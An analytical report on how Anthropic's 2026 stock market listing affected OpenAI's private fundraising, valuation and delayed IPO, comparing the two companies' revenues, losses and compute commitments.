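# Effects of Anthropic's 2026 IPO on OpenAI and the frontier AI race

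## The companies, their funding and the financial terms

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, went public in the largest stock market debut on record. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's closest rival, was still private and aimed to list in 2027. In the weeks before and after Anthropic's listing, OpenAI raised billions of dollars from private investors, told them that its losses had grown, and faced a new lawsuit from the state of California. On 4 December Pejic (2026) argued in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that the listing had left OpenAI with little hope of going public at its private valuation, and that the contest was now between Anthropic and Google.

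That is a claim about cause and effect, which timing alone cannot establish. OpenAI was already telling its staff in August that it was aiming for 2027. Judging the listing's effect requires knowing how these companies make and raise money, and how one company's share sale could affect another.

### Four frontier developers

Anthropic and OpenAI belong to a small group of frontier developers, companies that train AI models among the most capable available. The other two relevant here are Google and Meta. All four need enormous amounts of compute, the chips and data-centre time used to train and run models. They commit to much of it years ahead, but the money for it comes from different sources.

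Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which provided about 80% of its revenue around the time it first filed to list, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Customers subscribe to Claude, or pay by usage to connect their own software to it through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* names Claude Code, a programming tool, as the biggest driver of growth. In the year to the end of September, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, and about 250 brought in more than $10 million, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Revenue is still fairly concentrated. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, puts the top five customers at about a quarter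 of revenue, and nearly half comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic for users.

Until November, Anthropic paid for compute with sales revenue and private investors' money. It raised $65 billion in late May, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports $122 billion of cash and short-term investments on the company's balance sheet. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year. The company has purchase commitments and leases of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, which Rijo says run over the next two decades. It cannot cancel a large part of these commitments, and Tully put the non-cancellable share of seven contracts worth $630 billion at 70%.

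OpenAI grew as a consumer business. In its funding announcement of 31 March, OpenAI (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 50 million or more of them paying subscribers, and said that businesses supplied more than 40% of revenue. By early November, its president, Greg Brockman, put that share above half. The company also sells API access and a coding agent, Codex, and has shown advertisements in ChatGPT since February. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) notes that in August OpenAI expected the advertisements to bring in $1 billion a year.

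Sales do not cover OpenAI's costs, so private investors make up the difference. In the round that closed in March, they committed $122 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia also sell OpenAI cloud services and chips, so some of their money will return to them. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. OpenAI also had a bank credit line of about $4.7 billion, which was undrawn in March. By July, its own chip and data-centre commitments exceeded $665 billion, according to a figure from The Information repeated in Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

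Google is much more financially secure. Its parent, Alphabet, has been publicly traded since 2004 and makes its money from search advertising and, increasingly, from renting out computing power. Third-quarter revenue was $127.6 billion and operating income was $40.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026); cloud revenue had doubled in a year, and the Gemini app had reached a billion users. Google designs its own AI chips and also sells compute to its rivals. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud, and OpenAI lists Google among its suppliers, so part of the money they raise goes to Google.

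Even so, Alphabet's operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover its capital spending. That spending reached a record $51.4 billion in the quarter, and free cash flow, the cash left after it, was minus $9.1 billion (Gerut, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, 2026). Alphabet's commitments come to $1.08 trillion (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026), more than either Anthropic's or OpenAI's. By the start of June, the company had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

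Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is also a listed company, and advertising on those services funds its AI work. It has less of a business selling models to others. Pejic says its models lack influence in the market, though he names only Llama, an older family. Meta is mostly useful here as a comparison, because it can lose money on AI for years without raising a new round from investors.

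### The terms

In a private round, an unlisted company sells new shares to investors it chooses. The pre-money valuation is the value the parties put on the company before the new money arrives, and the post-money valuation adds that money. For example, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a pre-money valuation of $730 billion in February for the company's last completed round. The round ended with $122 billion of commitments, which brought the post-money valuation to $852 billion. The new investors' share of that is about 14%. The $122 billion includes $35 billion from Amazon that is conditional, so a post-money valuation can count money that a company does not yet have. A down round sells shares at a lower price than the round before it.

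An initial public offering (IPO), or listing, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which anyone can trade them on an exchange. The first buyers pay the offer price, which was $83 for Anthropic. Suppose a company sells 100 new shares at an offer price of $10 while its early backers sell 50 of theirs. The company receives $1,000 and the backers receive $500. If 1,000 shares exist afterwards, the company is worth $10,000 at the offer price, and this value changes as the shares trade. Buyers may get little control over the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can choose the majority of the board.

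Before an IPO, a company must file an S-1 with the US securities regulator, containing its accounts and a long list of risks. It can file a draft confidentially first. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had done so, which gave it the option to list, and OpenAI followed on 8 June, according to PitchBook (2026). The S-1 must be public for at least 15 days before the company starts presenting to investors. Anthropic published its filing 147 days after the draft and listed 24 days later.

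Annualised revenue is one of two measures in the accounts that cause most of the confusion. It scales revenue from a recent month or quarter up to a full year. OpenAI's revenue of $2 billion in March is $24 billion annualised, although the company had not actually made $24 billion in sales. The choice of period matters a great deal for a fast-growing company. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion annualised, yet it told investors that it had ended September at roughly $50 billion, as Dina reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Both figures can be right if September's revenue was much higher than July's.

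An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue. An adjusted operating loss leaves out some of those costs, typically the pay that employees receive in shares. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, but Nolan notes that it made a profit of $1.6 billion if share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions are excluded. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion. That figure leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion.

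### How a listing can reach a rival

Anthropic's share sale could affect OpenAI in several ways, some more plausible than others, even though OpenAI was not a party to it.

The most obvious way Anthropic's IPO could affect OpenAI is by changing how much money investors have for it, though it is not clear in advance whether this would hurt OpenAI or help it. A fund that puts a billion dollars into Anthropic cannot put the same billion into OpenAI. Pejic counts $107 billion that Anthropic raised in the IPO and a private placement, in a month when OpenAI was looking for up to $20 billion. The two companies also draw on some of the same investors. Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and BlackRock, which run large funds of listed shares, all had clients or funds in OpenAI's March round. But early backers who sell Anthropic shares could reinvest the cash in OpenAI, and a successful debut can make investors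 keener on the whole industry.

A listing also gives a company a public price that changes every trading day, while a private company's value changes only when someone negotiates a new funding round. Investors will use the listed price to judge private rivals. If the market values a listed firm with $100 of sales at $2,000, a private competitor with $60 of sales has to justify a valuation above $1,200, perhaps by pointing to faster growth. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, provided a benchmark before Anthropic did. In June, *SpaceX IPO* (Dina, 2026) expected trading in its shares to set the benchmark for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic is a closer match for OpenAI because it has no rocket business.

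Before Anthropic published its S-1, PitchBook found five gaps between what outsiders knew about the company and what they would need to know to justify its $965 billion private valuation. The S-1 replaced much of the guesswork with figures for which Anthropic is legally answerable. The public still learns OpenAI's results through unnamed people and documents that reporters have seen. OpenAI declined to comment when The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported its third-quarter results. Anthropic's filing puts pressure on OpenAI to disclose comparable figures. It also gives OpenAI a detailed description of its competitor's customers, contracts and weak points, a benefit that commentary on the listing tends to omit.

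Finally, listed shares are useful for paying staff and buying other companies, because recipients can look up their value and eventually sell them. Private companies also pay in shares, as OpenAI did with $2.6 billion in one quarter, but their employees must wait for the company to arrange a sale. Employees of a newly listed company usually have to hold their shares for some months, so hardly any of this advantage could have shown up by early December.

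### What would tie an event to the listing

An event may result from the listing, result from people expecting it, or merely happen at about the same time.

The listing itself can only have caused events after 19 November, which excludes most of what happened to OpenAI in 2026. Attributing a later event to the listing requires evidence beyond its timing. Good evidence would be an investor or executive citing Anthropic's share price, or the money it raised, as the reason for a decision. It could also be deal terms that refer to the share price, or a change in OpenAI's valuation that followed Anthropic's shares both up and down.

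Anthropic's IPO could influence rivals before it happened, because everyone in the industry knew from 1 June that the company might list. A decision made in July or October could therefore be a response to the expected share sale. Showing this would take a record from the time, such as a presentation to investors or a message to staff. *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes one such message from August. It reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that Anthropic could go public as early as September, and that OpenAI was running its own race and targeting 2027, or sooner if growth stayed strong. Anthropic's plans were evidently being discussed inside OpenAI. Friar denied that they set OpenAI's timetable, but a finance chief would want to reassure her staff either way, so her denial is weak evidence.

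Without evidence of either sort, it is sensible to assume coincidence. That assumption is stronger when an event was under way before June or follows a fixed calendar. OpenAI's $122 billion round closed two months before Anthropic filed its draft, and Alphabet publishes results every October. Cases where Anthropic and OpenAI respond to the same pressure are harder to judge. Each needs more compute than its sales can fund, so each would have been raising money in the autumn of 2026 even without the other.

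### Events from March to 4 December 2026

- 31 March: OpenAI closes a $122 billion private round at a post-money valuation of $852 billion.
- Late May: Anthropic raises $65 billion in a private round.
- 1 June: Anthropic submits a confidential draft S-1.
- 8 June: OpenAI submits its own.
- June: SpaceX lists.
- August: Friar tells OpenAI's staff that the company is aiming for a listing in 2027, or earlier.
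- Early October: the Financial Times reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September.
- 26 October: Anthropic publishes its S-1.
- 28 October: Alphabet reports third-quarter results.
- 2 November: Anthropic adds its third-quarter accounts to the S-1.
- 6 November: OpenAI receives the first $11 billion of a new private round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.
- 10 November: OpenAI gives investors its third-quarter figures.
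- 16 November: California sues OpenAI.
- 19 November: Anthropic lists on the Nasdaq exchange.
- 22 November: OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's AI chief call for limits on AI development.
- 1 December: Anthropic's shares pass $110.
- 4 December: Pejic publishes his argument that OpenAI can no longer list at its private valuation.

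## March to early November 2026: OpenAI puts off its listing and raises private money

### The March round and the June filings

OpenAI's $122 billion March round is the baseline for judging its later valuations. Articles from the autumn sometimes use the pre-money figure of $730 billion and sometimes the post-money figure of $852 billion. A valuation of $1.5 trillion is about double the pre-money figure but only 76% above the post-money one.

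The money OpenAI raised in March made it easier to delay the listing, because the company did not immediately need the proceeds of a share sale. But the delay may also hold up Amazon's conditional $35 billion. In the autumn, SoftBank was still raising money for its next payment to OpenAI, reportedly through about $11 billion in bonds, according to Dina's *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (2026).

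OpenAI submitted its draft S-1 in June, a week after Anthropic. Companies take months to prepare an S-1, so OpenAI must have started before Anthropic's announcement. At most, the announcement could have affected the day OpenAI submitted its draft. OpenAI also did not act as if it were racing to list. It said it might not list for a while, and later in June CNBC reported that it had set no date and had not yet held the usual meetings with investors.

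### Why the listing moved to 2027

On 26 June Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering a listing as late as 2027, which could mean going public after Anthropic. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had rejected an earlier debut at a lower valuation and was holding out for $1 trillion, about 17% above the company's March valuation. Shares in SoftBank, which expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell by as much as 13%. Its shareholders had been betting on an early listing.

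In August, Friar told staff that OpenAI aimed to list in 2027 or sooner, which turned the reported delay into a plan. She played down the date, calling an IPO "a milestone, another fundraise" and saying that the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) lists some less favorable circumstances. Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI on quarterly revenue, OpenAI's losses had widened sharply, several executives had left, and SpaceX's newly listed shares were trading unevenly. Investors also wanted a clearer view of OpenAI's finances before it listed. Any of these would be a good reason to wait, but Friar is not reported to have cited them.

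Altman then ruled out a 2026 listing. "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public," he told Fortune on 12 September. On 29 September he told Bloomberg TV that OpenAI was adjusting to a new level of AI capability and the safety requirements that came with it, and that it wanted to make some decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company". He did not cite price as a reason.

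The safety explanation had some basis. In the same week, OpenAI said it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had failed to meet internal safety standards. OpenAI's technology had also been involved in several security incidents, including one that targeted Australian government websites, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). If a listed company withheld a finished model, its management would have to defend the lost sales to shareholders every quarter. Still, the June and August accounts of the delay do not mention safety. Safety concerns may have strengthened a decision that OpenAI had already largely made for financial reasons.

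OpenAI's results gave it another reason to wait. Brockman said on 4 November that growth had slowed in the first half of the year. Deutscher reports that it picked up after the GPT-5.6 Sol model launched in June, helped by OpenAI's coding tools and its ChatGPT Work application. An S-1 published in the early autumn would have had to disclose the weak half-year. A listing in 2027 lets OpenAI show the recovery as well, if it lasts. In November, The Straits Times was still describing the listing as delayed until 2027.

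OpenAI's hope for a higher price, its slow first half and its safety troubles explain the delay well enough, and none of these accounts attributes it to Anthropic's listing. OpenAI knew of Anthropic's plans and might have preferred to let it test the market first, but this is a guess about motive.

### September: a private round in place of a share sale

Delaying the IPO also delayed the money it would raise, and by mid-September OpenAI was considering another private round. The Financial Times reported on 15 September that large investors had started early talks with the company about a valuation of around $1.2 trillion. The New York Times reported the next day that OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, citing demand for Codex and its newest models. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) covers both reports, which relied on unnamed sources.

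One of Bloomberg's sources, whom Dina cites, said a new round might allow OpenAI to list three to six months later than it otherwise would. Two weeks later, people familiar with the talks called it a bridge round, meaning that it would fund the company until its IPO. This doesn't fit well with Friar's account in August that the money raised in March had already given OpenAI all the flexibility it needed. OpenAI may simply have been taking money that investors were offering, or its compute bills may have been growing faster than it had planned.

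By 29 September, OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, not counting the new money, according to sources in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. One of them said investor demand was driving the round. The talks were at an early stage, and The Information reported that no investor had yet signed a term sheet, the short document that sets out a deal's main conditions.

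### October: the missing $20 billion of revenue

Investors asked to invest at a $1.4 trillion valuation would want to know OpenAI's sales, but the press published two very different figures within nine days.

On 29 September, Axios's *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, citing people familiar with the company's finances. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. A person familiar with the matter gave Reuters the same figure for September, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* (KSL, 2026). Axios then also reported the lower figure, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026).

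The $20 billion drop in OpenAI's reported annualized revenue over nine days reflected a difference in measurement, not a loss of business, according to an unnamed source in Wheatley's *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026). The higher figure, which Wheatley gives as $68 billion, included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners, while the lower figure was net.

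For example, suppose a cloud company sells $100 of access to an AI model and passes $30 to the developer. The developer reports $100 of revenue under gross accounting and $30 under net accounting, though the customer pays $100 and the developer receives $30 either way.

The higher figure was produced to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which it put at $65 billion for July, includes sales made through partners such as Amazon's and Google's clouds. Comparing that with OpenAI's net figure would make OpenAI look smaller than it was, so someone converted OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's method. This was a reasonable way to compare the two companies, but the converted number then circulated as though it were OpenAI's ordinary revenue.

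Accounts differ on who did the conversion that produced the $70 billion figure. *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese article based on Western press reports, says that OpenAI's investors did it to compare the two companies. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) attributes the figure to OpenAI, and Reuters' source also described the new figure as a drop from what the company had signalled. Investors had reason to feel misled if OpenAI supplied the higher figure without explaining it, but not if they calculated it themselves, in which case they misled only the newspapers. OpenAI declined to comment, so the only public explanation comes from anonymous sources.

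The correction lowers OpenAI's revenue much more than its growth rate. Bloomberg had reported in August that annualised revenue was above $40 billion, and a source said in late September that it had grown by 70% since July. Growth of 70% from $40 billion gives $68 billion, which is exactly Wheatley's figure. On the net measure, 鲍 reports about $30 billion at the end of July, so the rise to nearly $50 billion was about two-thirds in two months.

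OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had risen by 77%, but reports disagree about the period. Wheatley describes this as growth during the third quarter, while Deutscher and 鲍 describe it as growth over a year. Wheatley must be right, because OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was almost three times that of a year earlier, an increase of far more than 77%.

The stock market reacted to the lower figure at once. On 8 October, shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell by 8%. Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, fell by 5.5%, and Nvidia by 2.9%. The Nasdaq index lost 1.25%, its worst day since mid-August. Wheatley notes that the main indexes had opened lower before the Financial Times published its report and fell faster afterwards, so the report probably caused only part of the day's losses. Technology futures, which are bets on future share prices, rebounded the next day,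 according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026).

### A lower price and a smaller sum

Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI wants to push its valuation above 1.4 trillion dollars*, relays a Reuters report that by 21 October OpenAI was stepping up its efforts to raise about $30 billion. It wanted to secure investors' support before Anthropic's listing, then expected in mid-November.

The next day CNBC reported that OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $150 billion below the earlier figure. Some investors had resisted the $1.4 trillion valuation, according to the Financial Times, which had seen documents about the deal. OpenAI asked for signatures by 30 October. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* that investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the round with Coatue, an American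 investment firm, while OpenAI was negotiating with the Emirates for more computing capacity. A computing deal could make the investment worth more to both sides than its price suggests, although it is unclear from the reports whether either deal depended on the other.

OpenAI received the first $11 billion on 6 November. Two investors said that SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, had taken part, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). They did not mention Coatue. Up to $9 billion more could follow in the coming weeks, so OpenAI was now looking for at most $20 billion in total, down from at least $30 billion five weeks earlier.

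The round had not finished at that point. On 12 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC report that the total had reached $15 billion. Its commentary treats the round as complete, but $15 billion is $5 billion short of the maximum, and the CNBC headline gives only the amount raised. The safest description is that, a week before Anthropic listed, OpenAI had received a first instalment and added to it, and the round's final size was unsettled.

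The $1.25 trillion valuation excludes the new money. Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that Friar confirmed this in a television interview, and CNBC had said the same in October. Reuters was less clear, writing that the round "values the company at $1.25 trillion", which could easily mean the valuation afterwards. Adding the $15 billion would bring OpenAI's post-money valuation to $1.265 trillion, a difference of only about 1%. The new investors would own about 1.2% of OpenAI, whereas the March investors' commitments came to about 14%.

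Friar also said the price was almost 50% higher than in March. The valuation rose 47%, from $852 billion post-money in March to $1.25 trillion. The post-money figure is the right baseline because the new investors are buying into a company whose value already includes the March money. The price per share will have risen slightly less if OpenAI has issued more shares to employees since then.

OpenAI has not disclosed the other terms. They could matter as much as the price, because investors in late private rounds sometimes get extra protection, such as the right to additional shares if the company later lists at a lower valuation. That protection makes it less risky for an investor to agree to a high price. It is not publicly known whether anyone in this round received it.

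### Why OpenAI raised less than it had sought

The evidence on the whole suggests that OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking, but Friar disputes this. She said on television that the higher figure had started with a media report and had never come from OpenAI. Her account conflicts with Bloomberg's sources, who said in September that OpenAI was seeking $1.4 trillion, with two investors who told Reuters that it had first sought $1.5 trillion, and with documents obtained by the Financial Times. Friar spoke on the record and the others did not, but a finance chief in the middle of a fundraising has a strong reason to deny cutting the price. OpenAI may have mentioned $1.4 trillion in conversation without ever putting it in a formal offer, in which case both accounts could be true.

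The cut in valuation looks less dramatic beside the investors' opening bid. They offered $1.2 trillion in September, before the revenue story and the October fall in share prices, and two months before Anthropic's debut. The final valuation was $50 billion above that bid and at least $150 billion below what OpenAI reportedly wanted, which is an ordinary result when buyers hold out. October's events are not needed to explain why investors would not pay $1.4 trillion, because those who approached OpenAI in September were not offering that much. But the smaller amount of money they put in still needs explaining.

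Anthropic's listing is one possible explanation. Kitson's account is the best evidence that the expected share sale affected OpenAI at all in this period, because it describes what OpenAI was trying to do at the time and gives the listing as the deadline. However, the account is second-hand, and it concerns the timing of the round. A deadline weakens a seller's bargaining position, which might help explain why OpenAI accepted a lower price by 22 October. But no investor has said on record that they gave OpenAI less to save money for Anthropic.

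Anthropic's expected valuation fell as well as OpenAI's. Reuters reported on 7 November that sentiment towards AI companies had cooled over the previous month, and that some investors now valued Anthropic's planned IPO at about $1.5 trillion, down 25% from earlier expectations of roughly $2 trillion. OpenAI's expected valuation fell by 11% from $1.4 trillion, or by 17% if it did start at $1.5 trillion. These figures are loose, but the fall in both valuations suggests a common cause more than a shift of investors' money from OpenAI to Anthropic, which should have kept Anthropic's valuation up.

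Falling technology shares are the obvious common cause. Ehsan links the smaller, cheaper round to the sell-off in AI stocks, and notes that on 6 November Nvidia was still down 21.4% over one month, despite rising that day. When listed AI companies become cheaper, a fund has less reason to pay a high price for a private one whose shares it cannot easily sell.

OpenAI's revenue figures were partly responsible for that sell-off, so the two explanations overlap. The figures could also have put off investors directly. A price of $1.4 trillion would have been 20 times OpenAI's annualised revenue if that revenue was $70 billion, and 28 times if it was $50 billion. An investor who had relied on the higher figure and was willing to pay 20 times revenue would have cut the offer to $1 trillion. The actual price fell by much less, probably because prospective investors had the correct figure all along,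 since the $50 billion came from OpenAI's own presentation to them. If so, the discrepancy surprised stock market investors more than those considering the round.

Investors probably offered OpenAI less money, and the general fall in AI shares is the best-supported reason. OpenAI may also have chosen to take less, since Friar had said around the start of October that it was well capitalised, and a lower price means giving up more of the company for the same money. But raising $30 billion at $1.25 trillion would have given investors 2.3% of the company, against 2.1% at $1.4 trillion. OpenAI was unlikely to turn down $10 billion to avoid that difference when it was pressing investors for signatures and still had hundreds of billions of dollars of compute to pay for. Anthropic's approaching listing gave OpenAI a deadline and may also have cost it some money, but the evidence for that cost is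 much weaker.

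## October and November 2026: the two companies' accounts compared

Investors were still signing up for OpenAI's new round when Anthropic made its accounts public in an S-1 filed on 26 October. Anthropic added its July to September results on 2 November, and OpenAI described the same quarter privately to its investors on 10 November.

The two companies' figures differ in reliability. An S-1 must include audited annual accounts, but Rijo notes that Anthropic's quarterly figures are unaudited. OpenAI's figures were leaked, and leaked figures can be close but still wrong. Bloomberg had put Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter (adjusted profit as a share of revenue) at 11%, a figure Mowshowitz (2026) repeated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A few days later, the amended filing gave it as 15%.

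### Anthropic's revenue and losses

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its revenue for all of 2025 was about $4.6 billion.

The operating result has fluctuated much more. Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 was more than $8 billion, according to Reuters' account of the draft prospectus, as summarised in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but lost $693 million over the first half, so it must have lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter. It lost $567 million in the third quarter.

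Anthropic gives two main reasons for returning to a loss. It spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones, and it took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches its employees' charitable donations. If it had paid 12% less for the short-term compute, it would have broken even. Anthropic says its own dedicated data-centre capacity will replace the short-term contracts as it comes online (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

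Excluding the donation charge and share-based pay, Anthropic made a profit of $2.46 billion. This was only slightly higher than the second quarter's adjusted profit, which was about $2.2 billion based on the fall in the adjusted margin from 19% to 15%. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the two quarters, so about 95 cents of each additional dollar went on higher costs.

Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, and for the first half it was $80.7 billion. Both figures are poor measures of the business's performance because Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, a form of debt that turns into shares. When the company's valuation rises, the shares owed to noteholders are worth more, and accounting rules treat the increase as an expense. Such increases accounted for $21.9 billion of the third-quarter loss, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses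 $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). They involved no cash, so the operating loss is a much better figure to compare with OpenAI's.

### Anthropic's commitments and its customers

The amended filing also shows when Anthropic has to pay for the roughly $895 billion of compute and infrastructure it has committed to. About half, $447.5 billion, is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months from the end of September. Its third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion annualised, so if sales stopped growing, that year's payments would slightly exceed its revenue.

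Anthropic could get through such a year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public. It may also be able to avoid some of the payments, because $213.8 billion of the total comes from contracts that it has a right to end or that depend on conditions not yet met. It has no obvious way to avoid the remaining $682 billion or so. Some contracts require it to pay for capacity even if it goes unused. The total also leaves out compute deals with no fixed dollar amount, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion.

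OpenAI's spending commitments were above $665 billion in July, about 17 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, compared with 13 times for Anthropic. The OpenAI figure is older, and The Information may not have counted the same things as Anthropic did, so the difference between the two ratios should not carry much weight.

Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. Usage charges brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion. Customers who pay by usage can cut their bills by using Claude less. 程 reports that many of the largest customers have no long-term contract.

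Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million apiece. Some investors have guessed that they were the code editor Cursor and Microsoft's programming assistant, GitHub Copilot, but nobody has confirmed this. If the guess is right, Anthropic could lose this revenue fairly easily, because both products also let users choose models from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's dependence on its largest customers seems to have eased since then. According to the October filing, the top five supplied about a quarter of revenue, roughly the share that the top two supplied in 2025.

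The accounts show little sign that established customers were leaving. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers who were already paying a year earlier now spend around nine times as much as they did then. But because this measure covers a whole year, it can stay high for some time after spending begins to level off.

### OpenAI's third quarter

OpenAI's results first appeared in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Revenue rose nearly 50% from the second quarter's $6.7 billion, after growing only 18% in that quarter. Dina cites Bloomberg's reporters, who attributed the faster growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents, which carry out tasks for users.

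OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, yet its adjusted margin improved from minus 150% to minus 109%. The loss grew because adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while revenue rose by about $3.3 billion. The margin improved because revenue grew by a larger percentage than costs. OpenAI spent $2.09 for every dollar of sales in the third quarter, down from $2.51 in the second.

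The table gives both companies' results in billions of dollars. Anthropic's adjusted second-quarter profit and the unadjusted margins are calculated from the numbers above.

| | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.7 | about 10 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Growth on previous quarter | 18% | nearly 50% | 144% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | −10.1 | −10.9 | about +2.2 | +2.5 |
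| Adjusted margin | −150% | −109% | +19% | +15% |
| Operating result including share-based pay | not reported | −13.5 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Margin on that result | not reported | −135% | +8% | −3% |

Anthropic's accounts did not visibly change the terms of OpenAI's round. OpenAI had settled on a valuation of $1.25 trillion by 22 October, four days before the S-1 appeared, and investors paid in at that valuation on 6 November, four days after the amendment. Investors had seen some of the numbers earlier, since Reuters had described the draft prospectus by the start of October. They could still have held out for a lower price after reading the full filing, but there is no report that any did.

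OpenAI also seems to have been following its normal timetable, rather than replying to Anthropic, when it shared its results on 10 November. Friar had briefed investors in mid-August, about six weeks after the second quarter ended, and the November call came about six weeks after the third quarter ended.

### Whether OpenAI lost 24 times as much

One comparison puts OpenAI's third-quarter loss at 24 times Anthropic's, a ratio that appears to include OpenAI's share-based pay. Adding that $2.6 billion to OpenAI's adjusted loss of $10.9 billion gives $13.5 billion, about 24 times the $567 million loss that Anthropic reported. Without share-based pay, the ratio would imply an Anthropic loss of $454 million, which matches no figure in the filing.

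The ratio of 24 counts share-based pay in both companies' losses. Dividing OpenAI's adjusted loss, which excludes that pay, by Anthropic's unadjusted loss would understate the ratio at 19. The comparison is still imperfect because Anthropic's loss includes every operating cost, while OpenAI's adjusted figure may leave out items other than share-based pay. If it does, OpenAI's full loss was above $13.5 billion.

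Even so, the ratio of 24 is not useful, because Anthropic's loss was so close to zero. With no change in OpenAI's business, its loss would have been 13 times as large as Anthropic's if Anthropic's donation charge had been $500 million higher, and about 200 times as large if the charge had been $500 million lower. The second quarter has no such ratio, because Anthropic made a profit.

The gap in dollars is a better guide. OpenAI's result for one quarter was about $12.9 billion worse than Anthropic's with share-based pay included, and about $13.4 billion worse on the adjusted measure, which put Anthropic in profit. On both measures, OpenAI spent more than twice its revenue, while Anthropic roughly covered its costs.

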